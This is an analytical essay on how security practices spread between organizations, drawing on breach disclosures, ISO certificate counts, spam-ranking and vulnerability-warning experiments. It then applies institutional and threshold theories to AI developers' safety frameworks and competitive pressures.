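*The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) found that after a breach at a peer, companies reported fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls, which are flaws serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go unnoticed. The result also held for weaknesses in computer systems alone. If auditors had only become more suspicious, they would probably have found more weaknesses, so the drop suggests that controls improved. These companies were also more likely to have a security expert in top management, although companies can make such appointments for show.

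Companies that learn from a competitor's breach are reacting to a visible failure and may not adopt any of the competitor's practices, so this is not mimetic pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. This is consistent with the UK survey, in which more organizations reported reacting to an incident in their sector than to another organization's security measures.

Ashraf concluded that regulators could reduce risk across the market by making it easier for companies to learn of incidents elsewhere. US state legislators wrote laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches in order to protect people from identity theft. Ashraf and Sunder (2023) argue in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* that these laws also push managers to reduce the risk of a breach. If they are right, a law can change companies' security practices without requiring specific ones.

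### What companies disclose to the SEC

The SEC's 2023 rules could have given companies many more incidents to learn from. Besides the new section in annual reports, they require a listed company to report a security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company files the report under Item 1.05.

Few companies have done so. Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* counted 24 companies by December 5, 2024, about a year after the requirement took effect. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) found 54 reports from 36 companies by November 12, 2025. Twenty-one companies had filed one report, twelve had filed two and three had filed three. So about 12 companies filed for the first time in the second year.

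This decline doesn't show that there were fewer incidents, because companies also changed which heading they used. At first, some used Item 1.05 for incidents that were not material or that they had not yet assessed. In May 2024, a senior SEC official asked companies to keep that heading for material incidents. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a clear trend after that towards reporting other incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for miscellaneous events. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 under the voluntary heading and 15 under the mandatory one.

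The companies had all received the same instruction, and most large companies have securities lawyers who would have told them about it within days. Some perhaps also copied one another's choice of heading, and a researcher who saw only the filings might think that copying explained the pattern. The SEC's statement worked without changing the text of the rule because companies care how the SEC reads its rules, which makes this a clean example of coercive pressure.

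The rules do seem to have increased disclosure. The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures from 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024 and reported a 60 percent rise in the number of incidents disclosed, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). But Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but disclosed only the bare minimum. Greenberg Traurig noted that more recent filings gave more detail about the systems and data affected. Until filings also explain how the intruders got in, other companies can't learn from them which safeguard would have stopped the attack.

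### Counting security certificates

It's hard to draw an adoption curve from the yearly totals ISO publishes for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, although these should be the easiest company records to use because an auditor dates each certificate and ISO counts them every year.

| Year | Certificates | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 44,486 | 84,166 |
| 2022 | 71,549 | 120,128 |
| 2023 | 47,291 or 82,566 | 79,213 (with the lower count) |
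| 2024 | 96,709 | 179,877 |

GlobalSTD gives 47,291 certificates for 2023, which makes the total appear to double in 2024. *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade*, an ISO-funded report by Wu, Liu and Niu, gives 82,566, which puts growth in 2024 at 17 percent. China did not report for the 2023 survey, according to Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. It had 33,359 certificates in 2024, more than a third of the world total, so its absence would account for most of the gap between the two figures.

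Leaving out 2023, the number of certificates grew by about 27 percent a year from 2020 to 2022 and 16 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The slowdown could be the start of the flattening at the top of an S-curve. It could also result from changes in which certification bodies took part, since ISO warns that voluntary participation distorts trends.

Wu and colleagues found that countries with more certificates had more digital trade, and concluded that certification promotes trade. Trade could also lead to certification, because a company that starts selling software abroad meets foreign customers who ask for a certificate. The paper's two case studies, of the Chinese technology companies H3C and DPtech, support this possibility. In government, finance and telecommunications, a certificate is often compulsory for bidders or counts heavily in their score.

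### ISO 9000 across 85 countries

*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) is a careful study of how ISO 9000 spread between countries. ISO 9000 is a family of quality standards, older than ISO/IEC 27001, that auditors certify in much the same way. The study uses yearly counts of certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. Over that time the world total rose from about 47,000 to 272,000, and the share held by British companies, whose national standard was the model for ISO 9000, fell from 60 to 22 percent. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of ISO/IEC 27001.

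They measured coercive pressure by the size of government spending and of foreign investment in each country's economy, since governments and multinationals often require suppliers to have certificates. For normative pressure, they counted technical articles on subjects such as engineering and quality. They also used two trade measures. The first was high for countries that traded heavily with countries where many companies had certificates. A country that did half its trade with a partner that had 10,000 certificates, and half with a partner that had none, would score 0.5² × 10,000 = 2,500. The second was high for countries that traded in the same products as countries with many certificates, even if they did not trade with each other.

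| If this doubled | Certificates in the following year rose by about |
|---|---|
| Certificates in close trading partners | 65% |
| Government spending as a share of the economy | 38% |
| Foreign investment as a share of the economy | 29% |
| Certificates in countries trading in the same products | 11% |
| Technical articles per head | 1% (not significant) |

A doubling isn't equally realistic in every row, because government spending rarely doubles as a share of the economy, while a partner's certificates often doubled within a couple of years. When Guler and colleagues used a simpler regression, the results for government spending and for countries trading in the same products were no longer statistically significant, but those for foreign investment and trading partners remained significant.

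The largest effect, that of trade, is also the hardest to interpret. A company that exports to Germany may get a certificate because German customers demand it (coercive pressure), because its managers have come to see certification as normal (normative pressure), or because they copied German firms (mimetic pressure). A measure of trade can't distinguish the three pressures. Guler and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that in practice they "may prove difficult to disentangle".

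Another weakness of both trade measures is that they add up other countries' certificates, so they rise when certification grows everywhere, for any reason. Before Guler and colleagues added these and the other institutional measures, their model had certificates growing by about 59 percent a year in all countries. Afterwards, that general trend was only 7 percent. They took this to mean that certification spread through trade networks. But certification firms were selling their services worldwide in these years, and some of the effect of that selling would appear in the trade measures, much as the effect of Lederle's advertising had appeared as influence between doctors.

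### Why similar behavior doesn't prove imitation

Companies in the same industry can make the same choice because they are alike. Suppose that a safeguard is worth buying for 80 percent of banks and 20 percent of shops, and that every company decides for itself without looking at any other. A typical bank will find that 80 percent of other banks have the safeguard, and its own chance of having it is also 80 percent. For shops, both figures are 20 percent. A regression of a company's adoption on its peers' adoption would give a coefficient of

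(0.80 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 1

as if each company followed its industry exactly. A researcher who knows which companies are banks can correct for this. Many of the traits that matter are harder to observe, such as how much a company's directors worry about security.

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski showed that what he called the reflection problem remains even when a researcher has measured every relevant trait. A company's behavior affects the average of its industry, and the average may affect the company, so a researcher who sees the two move together can't tell from that alone which one moves the other. Someone who didn't know how mirrors work would have the same difficulty watching a person and their reflection.

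The problem shows up in a simple equation. Let S be a company's level of security and D the amount of customer data it holds, and let S̄ and D̄ be the averages of these in its industry. Suppose that

S = a + bS̄ + cD̄ + dD

Here b is the strength of imitation and d is the effect of the company's own data. The term c covers the possibility that an industry with a lot of data attracts more attackers to all its members, including those that hold little. Averaging the equation over the whole industry gives

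S̄ = a + bS̄ + (c + d)D̄

so S̄ = (a + (c + d)D̄) / (1 − b). Putting this back into the first equation gives

S = a/(1 − b) + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)]D̄ + dD

From these data, a researcher can estimate only d and the number in square brackets, which depends on both imitation and the attackers. For example, both numbers could equal 1 in an industry with strong imitation and no effect of attackers (b = 0.5, c = 0) and in an industry with no imitation and a strong effect of attackers (b = 0, c = 1). The two industries would produce identical records, however many companies the researcher studied.

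But they would respond differently to a policy. Suppose a subsidy directly raises every company's security by one point. Without imitation, the average rises by one point. If b is 0.5, each company also responds to the others' improvement, and the average rises by 1/(1 − 0.5), or two points. A regulator who mistakes the effect of attackers for imitation would expect twice the subsidy's actual benefit.

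Researchers often try to avoid the problem by using the industry's average from last year, as Guler and colleagues did for countries. This year's decisions can't affect last year's average. But an industry's traits and the criminals interested in it change slowly, so last year's average contains most of the same information as this year's.

Influence between companies is easier to detect when they have different sets of peers. A software supplier may serve a bank and a hospital that have no contact with each other. If something raises the hospital's standards, the supplier may improve, and the bank may then follow the supplier. The bank's improvement would be evidence of influence if nothing else affected both the bank and the hospital. This condition is hard to meet because companies that share suppliers often share attackers and auditors too.

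Studying how companies respond to a competitor's breach avoids the reflection problem, because their later improvements cannot have caused the breach. But a shared cause could still explain both the breach and the improvements, since criminals who break into one company usually try others in the same industry. To rule that out, a researcher needs an influence that reaches some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to their security.

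## Field experiments on peer comparison and warnings

Researchers can create this kind of influence by sending a message to randomly chosen companies. Causes that companies share then affect those that got the message and those that didn't equally. The reflection problem doesn't arise either, because the companies' behavior doesn't affect who gets the message. But the comparison measures only the effect of the message, and a manager who ignores an email from a university may still copy a rival they admire.

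Spam is a convenient subject for these experiments because researchers can measure a company's outgoing spam from anti-spam groups' records, without asking the company. Most spam comes from computers that criminals have taken over without the owners' knowledge, and most of the harm falls on other people. A company therefore has little reason of its own to clean up, and researchers can test whether concern for its reputation motivates it.

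### Ranking networks by their spam

In May 2011, Andrew Whinston's group at the University of Texas at Austin opened SpamRankings.net, a website that published a monthly list of the ten networks in a country that had sent the most spam. John Quarterman, a member of the group, explained that organizations, like people, care how they look next to their competitors, so a public comparison should bring pressure from peers and customers. *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management?*, a later account of the project, treats being on the list as a punishment.

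Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, compared 1,718 networks in eight countries. They chose four countries where they expected to get attention, rather than assigning countries at random, and published rankings for them. They matched each of the four with a country of roughly similar population and spam volume, for which they collected the same data but published nothing.

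| Country with public rankings | Fall in monthly spam | Matched country without rankings | Fall in monthly spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | Indonesia | 50% |
| Canada | 49% | Malaysia | 42% |
| Belgium | 56% | Netherlands | 71% |
| Turkey | 45% | Iran | 20% |

Spam fell everywhere, probably in part because Microsoft and others shut down Rustock, a huge network of infected computers, in 2011. It fell further in the ranked country in three of the four pairs. But if the rankings had no effect and either country in a pair was equally likely to see the larger drop, the ranked country would have the larger drop in at least three pairs 5 times in 16.

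Tang and colleagues estimated that the rankings cut spam by about 16 percent, after adjusting for each network's size and earlier spam. The adjustment shrank the estimate by more than four-fifths, because the ranked networks had sent only about half as much spam beforehand and had several times as many internet addresses. When they used the logarithm of spam instead, the coefficient of −2.82 implied a fall of 94 percent, which is hard to believe. The rankings may well have reduced spam, but the study can't establish by how much.

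The heaviest spammers responded most. Networks also cut their spam less when the worst offender in their country sent more, perhaps because they looked better by comparison. The security chief of one medical center that topped the list told the researchers that thousands of messages had come from one user and stopped as soon as she changed her password. The next month, the center had to ask another user to do the same.

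### Private and public reports

In a second experiment, described in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (2016), He, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned treatments to 7,919 US organizations. According to Brooks's *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, they put the organizations in groups of three, matched by industry and size, and gave each member of a group a different treatment.

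| Treatment | Change in spam over six months, compared with no contact |
|---|---|
| No contact | – |
| A private report with the firm's spam volume, some of the addresses responsible and its rank among its peers | None |
| A similar report, with notice that anyone could look up the figures on a public website | Down by a third among the heaviest quarter of spammers, with little change among the rest |

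The private report mostly gave firms a chance to learn, although its ranking also showed each firm how it compared with its peers. If managers mainly wanted to keep up with other firms, the ranking alone should have prompted some of them to act. The public report added a threat to the firm's reputation, and the heavy spammers responded only when the report was public. Technology firms and service firms, such as banks and hospitals, responded most.

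This doesn't exactly match any of the three institutional pressures. Firms that fear losing customers are responding to organizations they depend on, which is close to coercive pressure. The firms in the experiment were not copying a practice, because the ranking showed how much spam their peers sent but not how the better ones had reduced it.

The one-third figure is less certain than an effect across all firms would be, because the heaviest quarter contains only about 660 firms per treatment and He and colleagues used machine learning to help identify which kinds of firms responded. They also report significant peer effects within industries. The evidence for these is probably weaker than the evidence for the effect of ranking itself, because the matching gave every industry about the same share of publicly ranked firms, so industries differed little in their exposure to ranking. If firms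 did influence their peers, some of the firms that received nothing would have improved too, and the experiment would understate the effect of publicity.

Zhuang, Choi and colleagues ran a similar trial in 2017, reported in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, with 1,262 firms in mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. They emailed a random half of the firms up to three times, two months apart. Each email gave the firm's spam and phishing figures, its rank among its peers and a link to a public website with the same information.

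By one measure, the emails reduced spam by about 13 percent overall and by about 35 percent among firms with a record of spam before the trial. By another measure, the overall effect was close to zero. About 41 percent of the firms that received an email opened one. If unopened emails had no effect, the 13 percent average would mean a fall of about 28 percent among firms that opened one. That assumption is doubtful, because a firm that didn't open an email could still hear about its public listing from a customer.

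The effect seemed to fade. Spam fell by about 15 percent after the first email and 16 percent after the second, but only 7 percent after the third, and that last decrease could be due to chance. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that firms had stopped paying attention, though the margins of error are wide enough that the third email may have worked as well as the others.

The emails had no clear overall effect on the number of phishing sites that firms hosted. Zhuang and colleagues point out that the owner of a phishing site may be a paying customer of the company hosting it. Among firms outside the hosting business, they found a borderline statistically significant reduction.

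### Warnings about specific flaws

A spam report tells a firm that something is wrong somewhere on its network. Other researchers have sent network operators a list of the exact machines that need fixing. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, did this for three problems:

- industrial control systems, such as those that run factories and buildings, that anyone on the internet could reach
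- servers whose firewalls were stricter for IPv4 addresses than for those in the newer system, IPv6
- misconfigured servers that attackers were using to flood other people's networks with traffic

The researchers randomly divided the operators' published contact addresses into groups. They emailed some directly. For others, they gave the list of machines to the operator's national computer emergency response team. For another group, they asked US-CERT, the US government's team, to pass the list on.

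| How the warning went out | Fixed at least one firewall problem within two days | Fixed at least one industrial system within two days |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed email from the researchers to the operator | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Through the national response team | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Through US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Li and colleagues suspect that US-CERT never forwarded the lists, and the national teams differed widely in whether they acted. The comparison is therefore better evidence of whether the warnings arrived than of whether operators trust university researchers more than official bodies. It also shows that the security profession's network, though good at spreading ways of working among its members, can be a poor way to reach everyone else.

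After two weeks, operators who got the detailed email were three times as likely as unwarned ones to have fixed an industrial system, and 2.4 times as likely to have fixed a firewall. The firewall comparison is weaker because Li and colleagues had to warn everyone before a related study came out, so they compared the warned operators with the repair rate in the previous 25 days. Even with the best message, at most 18 percent of operators had fixed anything, including those who fixed only one machine out of hundreds. The warnings had no significant effect on the servers used in flooding attacks. Many of their owners had probably ignored earlier warnings, so most of them may have been people who don't respond to warnings.

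The wording of the emails mattered less than their delivery. Detailed emails did better than short ones at first, but the difference could have been due to chance and narrowed over time. About 17 percent of operators who were sent a link to more information followed it, and at most 40 percent of those then fixed the problem. Translating the emails into German and Dutch seemed to make them less effective. Some recipients suspected that a message in their own language from an American university was a scam.

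Most of the repairs prompted by the warnings came within a day or so. The repairs already made stayed in place, but by the fifth day the warned operators who had not yet acted were fixing their firewalls no faster than unwarned operators, and a second warning did not help.

A 2014 campaign suggests why a specific warning can work after general publicity has stopped working. Repairs of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, had stalled with 2.4 percent of HTTPS servers still vulnerable, despite worldwide news coverage. Warning operators about their own machines raised the rate of repair by 47 percent. All 17 operators who replied and answered a survey said they had already known about Heartbleed and made some repairs. Many had missed the machines named in the warning or did not control them. In Rogers's terms, they did not need persuading, so their slow repairs were not a sign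 of resistance.

### Why most warnings fail

In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried to warn the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. They sent 35,832 reports, but only 2,064, or 5.8 percent, reached someone. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40 percent of the time, making roughly 830 repairs, or 2.3 percent of the reports sent. A quarter of the websites were no longer vulnerable after a month, so most of the repairs must have had other causes. The warned group did only slightly better than the control group.

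The 40 percent figure also overstates the effect a warning would have if it reached everyone. Owners who read messages sent to a published address are probably more careful than those who don't, and more likely to have fixed the problem without a warning.

*Make notifications great again* lists some ways a warning can fail. The sender may be unable to work out whom to contact, and the recipient may distrust, overlook or misunderstand the message. These problems grow with the number of warnings. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes it as a challenge to find reliable contact details for so many recipients.

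Reaching the right person is not enough if that person has no reason to act. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) examined a way around both obstacles: quarantine, which cuts off a vulnerable machine until its owner fixes it. An owner who is cut off will soon look for the reason, and has to fix the machine to reconnect. Quarantine is much closer to coercive pressure than an email is.

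Google's warnings about hijacked websites put some of the same pressure on owners by driving visitors away. Of the 760,935 hijackings recorded in 2014 and 2015, owners cleaned up 54.6 percent of those that triggered a full-page browser warning and 43.4 percent of those that triggered only a label in search results. Where Google also contacted the owner directly, owners cleaned up over 75 percent. But Google did not assign the warnings at random. The two kinds of warning dealt with different attacks, and Google could directly contact only owners who had signed up for its website tools, who were probably more attentive than most.

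### Costly practices and professional habits

None of these trials included a letter from a regulator with the power to fine. The US government's DMARC directive came close, but it applied to all federal civilian agencies at once, so there was no comparable group without the order. A trial that separated the effects of learning, reputation and coercion would need at least three versions of the same letter: one with only the facts, one that also announced that the facts would be public, and one that also gave a deadline and a penalty.

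The repairs in these trials, such as changing a password or closing a gap in a firewall, were also quick and easy to undo. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate takes money, staff time and the agreement of several departments. The weak response in the trials doesn't necessarily mean that companies would do even less about more demanding measures. A warning may go to a junior employee who has no reason to care, whereas a decision about a certificate is more likely to reach managers who worry about customers and competitors.

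The trials were short partly for ethical reasons. Researchers who know that a company's machines are vulnerable can't wait years to warn it so they can see what its competitors do. Li and colleagues wrote to their control groups when the study ended. Trials that publish rankings can run longer, but those also lasted only months.

Professional influence is even harder to assign at random. Researchers could assign places in an oversubscribed course by lottery and follow the applicants' employers for several years. But some people who took the course would move to companies whose applicants had lost the lottery and bring what they had learned with them. The more these practices spread through hiring, the smaller the measured difference between the two groups of companies would be.

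## What the theories predict for AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, form a small field that meets almost every condition for its members to grow alike. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' policies on severe risks, counts five leaders: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. With the companies close behind them, the field has about 20 members. Most depend on Nvidia for chips and on a handful of companies for data centers and investment, and some of these suppliers, such as Google, are also their rivals. Researchers often move from one developer to another. Developers also have no settled measure of safety for comparing themselves. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that existing risk standards are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are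 not updated fast enough to keep pace with the technology.

DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses imply that companies in a field like AI development should quickly become similar. But this is only one field, and its members also read the same news and answer to many of the same lawmakers, so similarity alone would be weak evidence for the theory. Better tests would compare developers with one another, or compare how different practices spread among them.

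### Copying the leader

A developer that can't tell which of its peers is safest will probably copy the one that looks successful. Outsiders can see revenue, user numbers and scores on capability tests, none of which measures safety. A developer may even lead on these measures partly because it spends less time on safety testing.

The theories' predictions are easiest to check in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on how they test models for severe risks and what they will do at set levels of capability. When a developer revises its framework, researchers can check whose provisions it moved toward. Revisions should move toward the framework of the market leader at the time if developers copy success, and toward the strongest provisions, whoever wrote them, if they choose on merit. These predictions can differ, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found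 that companies outside the leading five sometimes had the best score on a criterion. A leader might still have a good reason not to borrow from those companies, because strong promises about dangerous capabilities are easy to make when a company's models are far from having them.

Developers should also converge quickly on one form of safety policy when they have few examples to copy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and lists twelve published examples. A developer writing its first policy therefore had few others to look at, all with the same origin. If the theory holds, each new policy will share more parts with the earlier ones, even when the developers sell different products. The prediction fails if later policies split into distinct types.

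AI developers' frameworks would have some similarities even without copying, because any sensible plan for a dangerous technology has to say what to measure and what to do about the result. Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying, as the identical DMARC records were. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), a study of how financial organizations manage the risks of AI, found that they converged on certain processes and oversight structures but differed in the details, and that institutional theory explained only part of the convergence. By analogy, AI developers' frameworks should converge on the same headings before they converge on the same numbers.

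### What outsiders check

Dependence on the state or on large customers should make developers alike in whatever those parties check. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes US state bills converging on a requirement to implement and publish a safety framework. The federal government checks something else when it buys. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports a July 2025 order requiring agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Developers that sell a lot to federal agencies should therefore document neutrality in similar ways, but be no more alike than other developers in how they handle severe risks. If their similarity doesn't vary with how much they sell to the government, dependence is not the cause.

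An accord signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 can test how far such pressure reaches. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord carries no penalties, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms partly as telling the companies to police themselves. If the accord has changed what people expect of a proper developer, companies that did not sign can be expected to set up the same four layers. If only the six signatories do so, their relationship with the White House is enough to explain it.

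### Tests, limits and promises

Professionals who move between AI developers will probably spread testing methods faster than limits on release. A researcher who knows how to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack can run the same test at a new employer within weeks. A rule against releasing models above a set capability level needs executives' agreement and may prevent a launch. Rivals can also share methods without anyone changing jobs. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

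Researchers could check this by recording when each developer adopted each test and each limit, and seeing whether tests or limits reach half of the field sooner. A developer should also be more likely to adopt a test in the year after it hires someone from a company that uses that test. Author lists on published papers would show many of these moves. But a developer that has already decided to start a kind of testing will look for someone who knows how to do it, so the hire could come first without being the cause.

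Limits on release also have opponents, such as investors who want a return. Like the cooperatives that Schneiberg studied, these limits should therefore spread mainly where employees, campaigners or lawmakers push for them. Elsewhere they should stall, even if the first developers to adopt them do well.

Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, suggest another way to see who is behind a decision. An analyst goes through policy statements and other records and counts the terms typical of a particular way of thinking, such as "return on investment" for a corporation or "fairness metrics" for a profession. If professionals spread the tests, passages on testing should use mostly professional terms and passages on release mostly corporate ones. This evidence would be weak, because companies write most of these texts for outsiders.

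Institutional theory predicts that developers will adopt expensive, hard-to-inspect practices in name more than in substance, which it calls decoupling. Protecting a model from theft by a foreign intelligence service is expensive, and reading the developer's policy doesn't reveal whether it has done so. Publishing test results costs little, and anyone can see whether they have appeared. The gap between promise and practice should therefore be wider for protection against theft. If people with inside access, such as auditors or government testers, find the same gap for cheap and visible practices, haste or disorganization would be a better explanation than decoupling.

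*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Investigators can test the theories further by checking, after each incident, whether the developer's own policy already promised the missing safeguard. If it usually did, the problem is symbolic adoption; otherwise, the practice had not spread that far.

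Finally, abandonment by a leader should spread, as it did among the radio stations Greve studied. Other developers should be more likely to drop a commitment in the months after the leader drops it, especially if they compare themselves with the leader. If they all drop it within days of an election or a new law, they are probably responding to that event rather than to the leader.

### One defector among twenty

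In a field this small, the outcome can depend on one company. Suppose that 20 developers all follow a costly limit on release. Each has what Granovetter calls a threshold, the number of others that must drop the limit before it will. Two developers have a threshold of 1, and the other 18 have thresholds from 2 to 19, one at each number. No developer will go first, so the limit looks secure.

If any one of the 20 drops the limit for reasons of its own, such as a new chief executive, all the others follow. According to Macy and Evtushenko, a cascade reaches everyone in a group of N members exactly when, for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L members have a threshold of L or less. At first the condition fails at L = 0, because no developer has a threshold of 0. Once any developer's threshold falls to 0, the condition holds for every L.

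One company can also stop the collapse. If the defector is one of the two developers with a threshold of 1, and the developer with a threshold of 5 decides never to drop the limit, then five developers drop it and fifteen keep it. The number that drop it can be anything from 1 to 19, depending on which developer holds out. An observer who knew the average attitude in the field, but not who held which view, could not have forecast the result.

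Some safety frameworks contain a clause that lets the developer relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is close to a written threshold of 1, because a single rival's release is enough to permit the change, though the clause doesn't require it.

Randomness in individual decisions makes large groups more predictable, but it has much less of this effect in small groups. In simulations by Macy and Evtushenko, random behavior led groups of 1,000 to full participation within ten rounds. In groups of ten, the share taking part after 100 rounds still had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across runs, compared with 27 when members followed their thresholds exactly. A field of 20 developers is much closer in size to the smaller group.

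An S-curve fitted to the dates on which developers adopted a practice would not help much either. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) showed that nobody can reliably estimate the eventual number of adopters, N, until roughly N^(2/3) have adopted. If all 20 developers will adopt, that is seven or eight. With the typical Bass values p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the field would get there after about 5.4 years, less than a year before the rate of adoption peaks. The result strictly applies to very large populations, so these figures are only a rough guide.

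A list of AI developers gives the number that could adopt a practice, but a forecaster needs N, the number that will. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) adds that if a population contains groups that behave differently, early data may not help predict where the curve will turn or end. Developers with and without large safety teams may well be two such groups.

Abandonment makes the curve harder still to read. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of Bass-type models, includes a version in which adopters drop out. Without its random noise, and with F as the share of developers that currently follow the practice, it is

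dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

where μ is the rate at which they give it up. With the same p and q and a μ of 0.2 a year, the number following the practice levels off at about 11 of the 20. An observer might conclude that the other nine are opposed, when in the model developers keep joining and leaving.

### If practices must pay, or competition erodes them

The simplest rival view is that developers adopt safety practices only for commercial benefit, such as winning customers, preventing expensive incidents or heading off regulation. If so, companies that sell to banks and hospitals should adopt outside testing early, and developers should drop it when customers stop asking for it, whatever the leading developer does. A practice that the leader adopts without any visible commercial benefit would help test this view. If other developers followed, that would support the view that they copy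 the leader, and if none did, it would support the commercial view. Defenders of the commercial view would have to name the benefit in advance, because otherwise they could count the approval of peers as a benefit and explain any result.

A more pessimistic view is that competition weakens restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research into more capable models. Each gains by arriving first but bears only part of the risk that its speed adds. In the main scenario, the developers race and put half their computing power into capability research. They go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common rule that cut capability research almost to zero would lengthen this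 period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 6 percent.

If only one developer slows to that pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. An observer might attribute the rivals' slowdown to imitation, although the model doesn't include imitation. Gan also predicts that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. When every developer's share of safety research rises from 5 to 25 percent in the model, developers increase capability research to 75 percent of their computing power, which offsets part of the safety gain. On this view, safety practices that don't limit speed could spread widely while developers move faster.

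The figures are illustrative and don't measure real developers. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research, which means the model can't show that real competition is that strong. The 75 percent comes from an outside scenario, and changing it to 25 percent shrinks the gap in risk between racing and the common rule from 69 to 21 percentage points. The model also leaves out the pressures on which institutional isomorphism depends, because no regulator, customer or employee rewards restraint and developers can't gain or lose anyone's approval.

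### When the lowered standard spreads

A developer can also keep a practice while its standard slips. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because of a failed seal. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but every safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Engineers at first had to show that a launch was safe, but later anyone who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe. The managers who approved Challenger's launch sincerely thought it was the right decision.

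Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, divisions of labor that keep warnings from people who could act on them, and overseers who lose their independence. They see all four in AI development. For example, AI developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks. Boeing employees similarly did much of the official safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

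The lack of a mature standard links this argument to institutional isomorphism. Barkett and colleagues point out that industry practice then becomes the baseline. If one developer releases a model after a shorter round of testing and nothing goes wrong, its rivals can treat the shorter round as normal. The lower standard spreads through the same copying that would spread a better one. An auditor who checks whether each developer followed its own policy will find nothing wrong, because the developers have loosened their policies too.

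Researchers could look for this by tracking one kind of test result over several years. If a result that once delayed a release no longer does, first at one developer and then at others, without new evidence that it is harmless, the standard has loosened. Barkett and colleagues propose a related test for revisions to safety frameworks. If developers are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen the thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events and make the language more permissive.

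The two kinds of event overlap, though, because a rival's release adds competitive pressure and also gives some information about what happens when such a model is in public use. Loosening a rule can be right if the old rule was too cautious. It would help if the people who judge whether a revision is stricter or looser did not know its date.

The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Other organizations may also have drifted but corrected themselves in time. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the pattern in all five industries covered, but the review looked at research that applied the concept, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. They concede that AI developers are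 more aware of these risks than NASA was, and that it is hard to verify their claim that awareness is not enough.

| View | Who takes up a costly practice | What comes shortly before a developer weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional isomorphism | Developers that compare themselves with a prominent adopter | The leader weakens it |
| Practices must pay | Developers whose customers ask for it | Customers stop asking |
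| Competition erodes restraint | Few, unless a rule binds everyone | A rival gains ground |
| Normalization of deviance | Many, though the standard may slip | A run of releases without a disaster |

These events can happen together. A leading developer may weaken a commitment after a year without disasters because a rival has gained ground, and other developers may then do the same. With about 20 developers and a few revisions each, researchers trying to explain a change will often have to rely on the order of events and on what people inside the companies say.

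### Whether the shared practice works

Both theories explain why a practice is common, but not whether it makes AI safer, even if every developer follows it. A practice that spread by imitation may be useful or useless. For example, hybrid corn raised yields and forced password changes did little for security, but both became standard.

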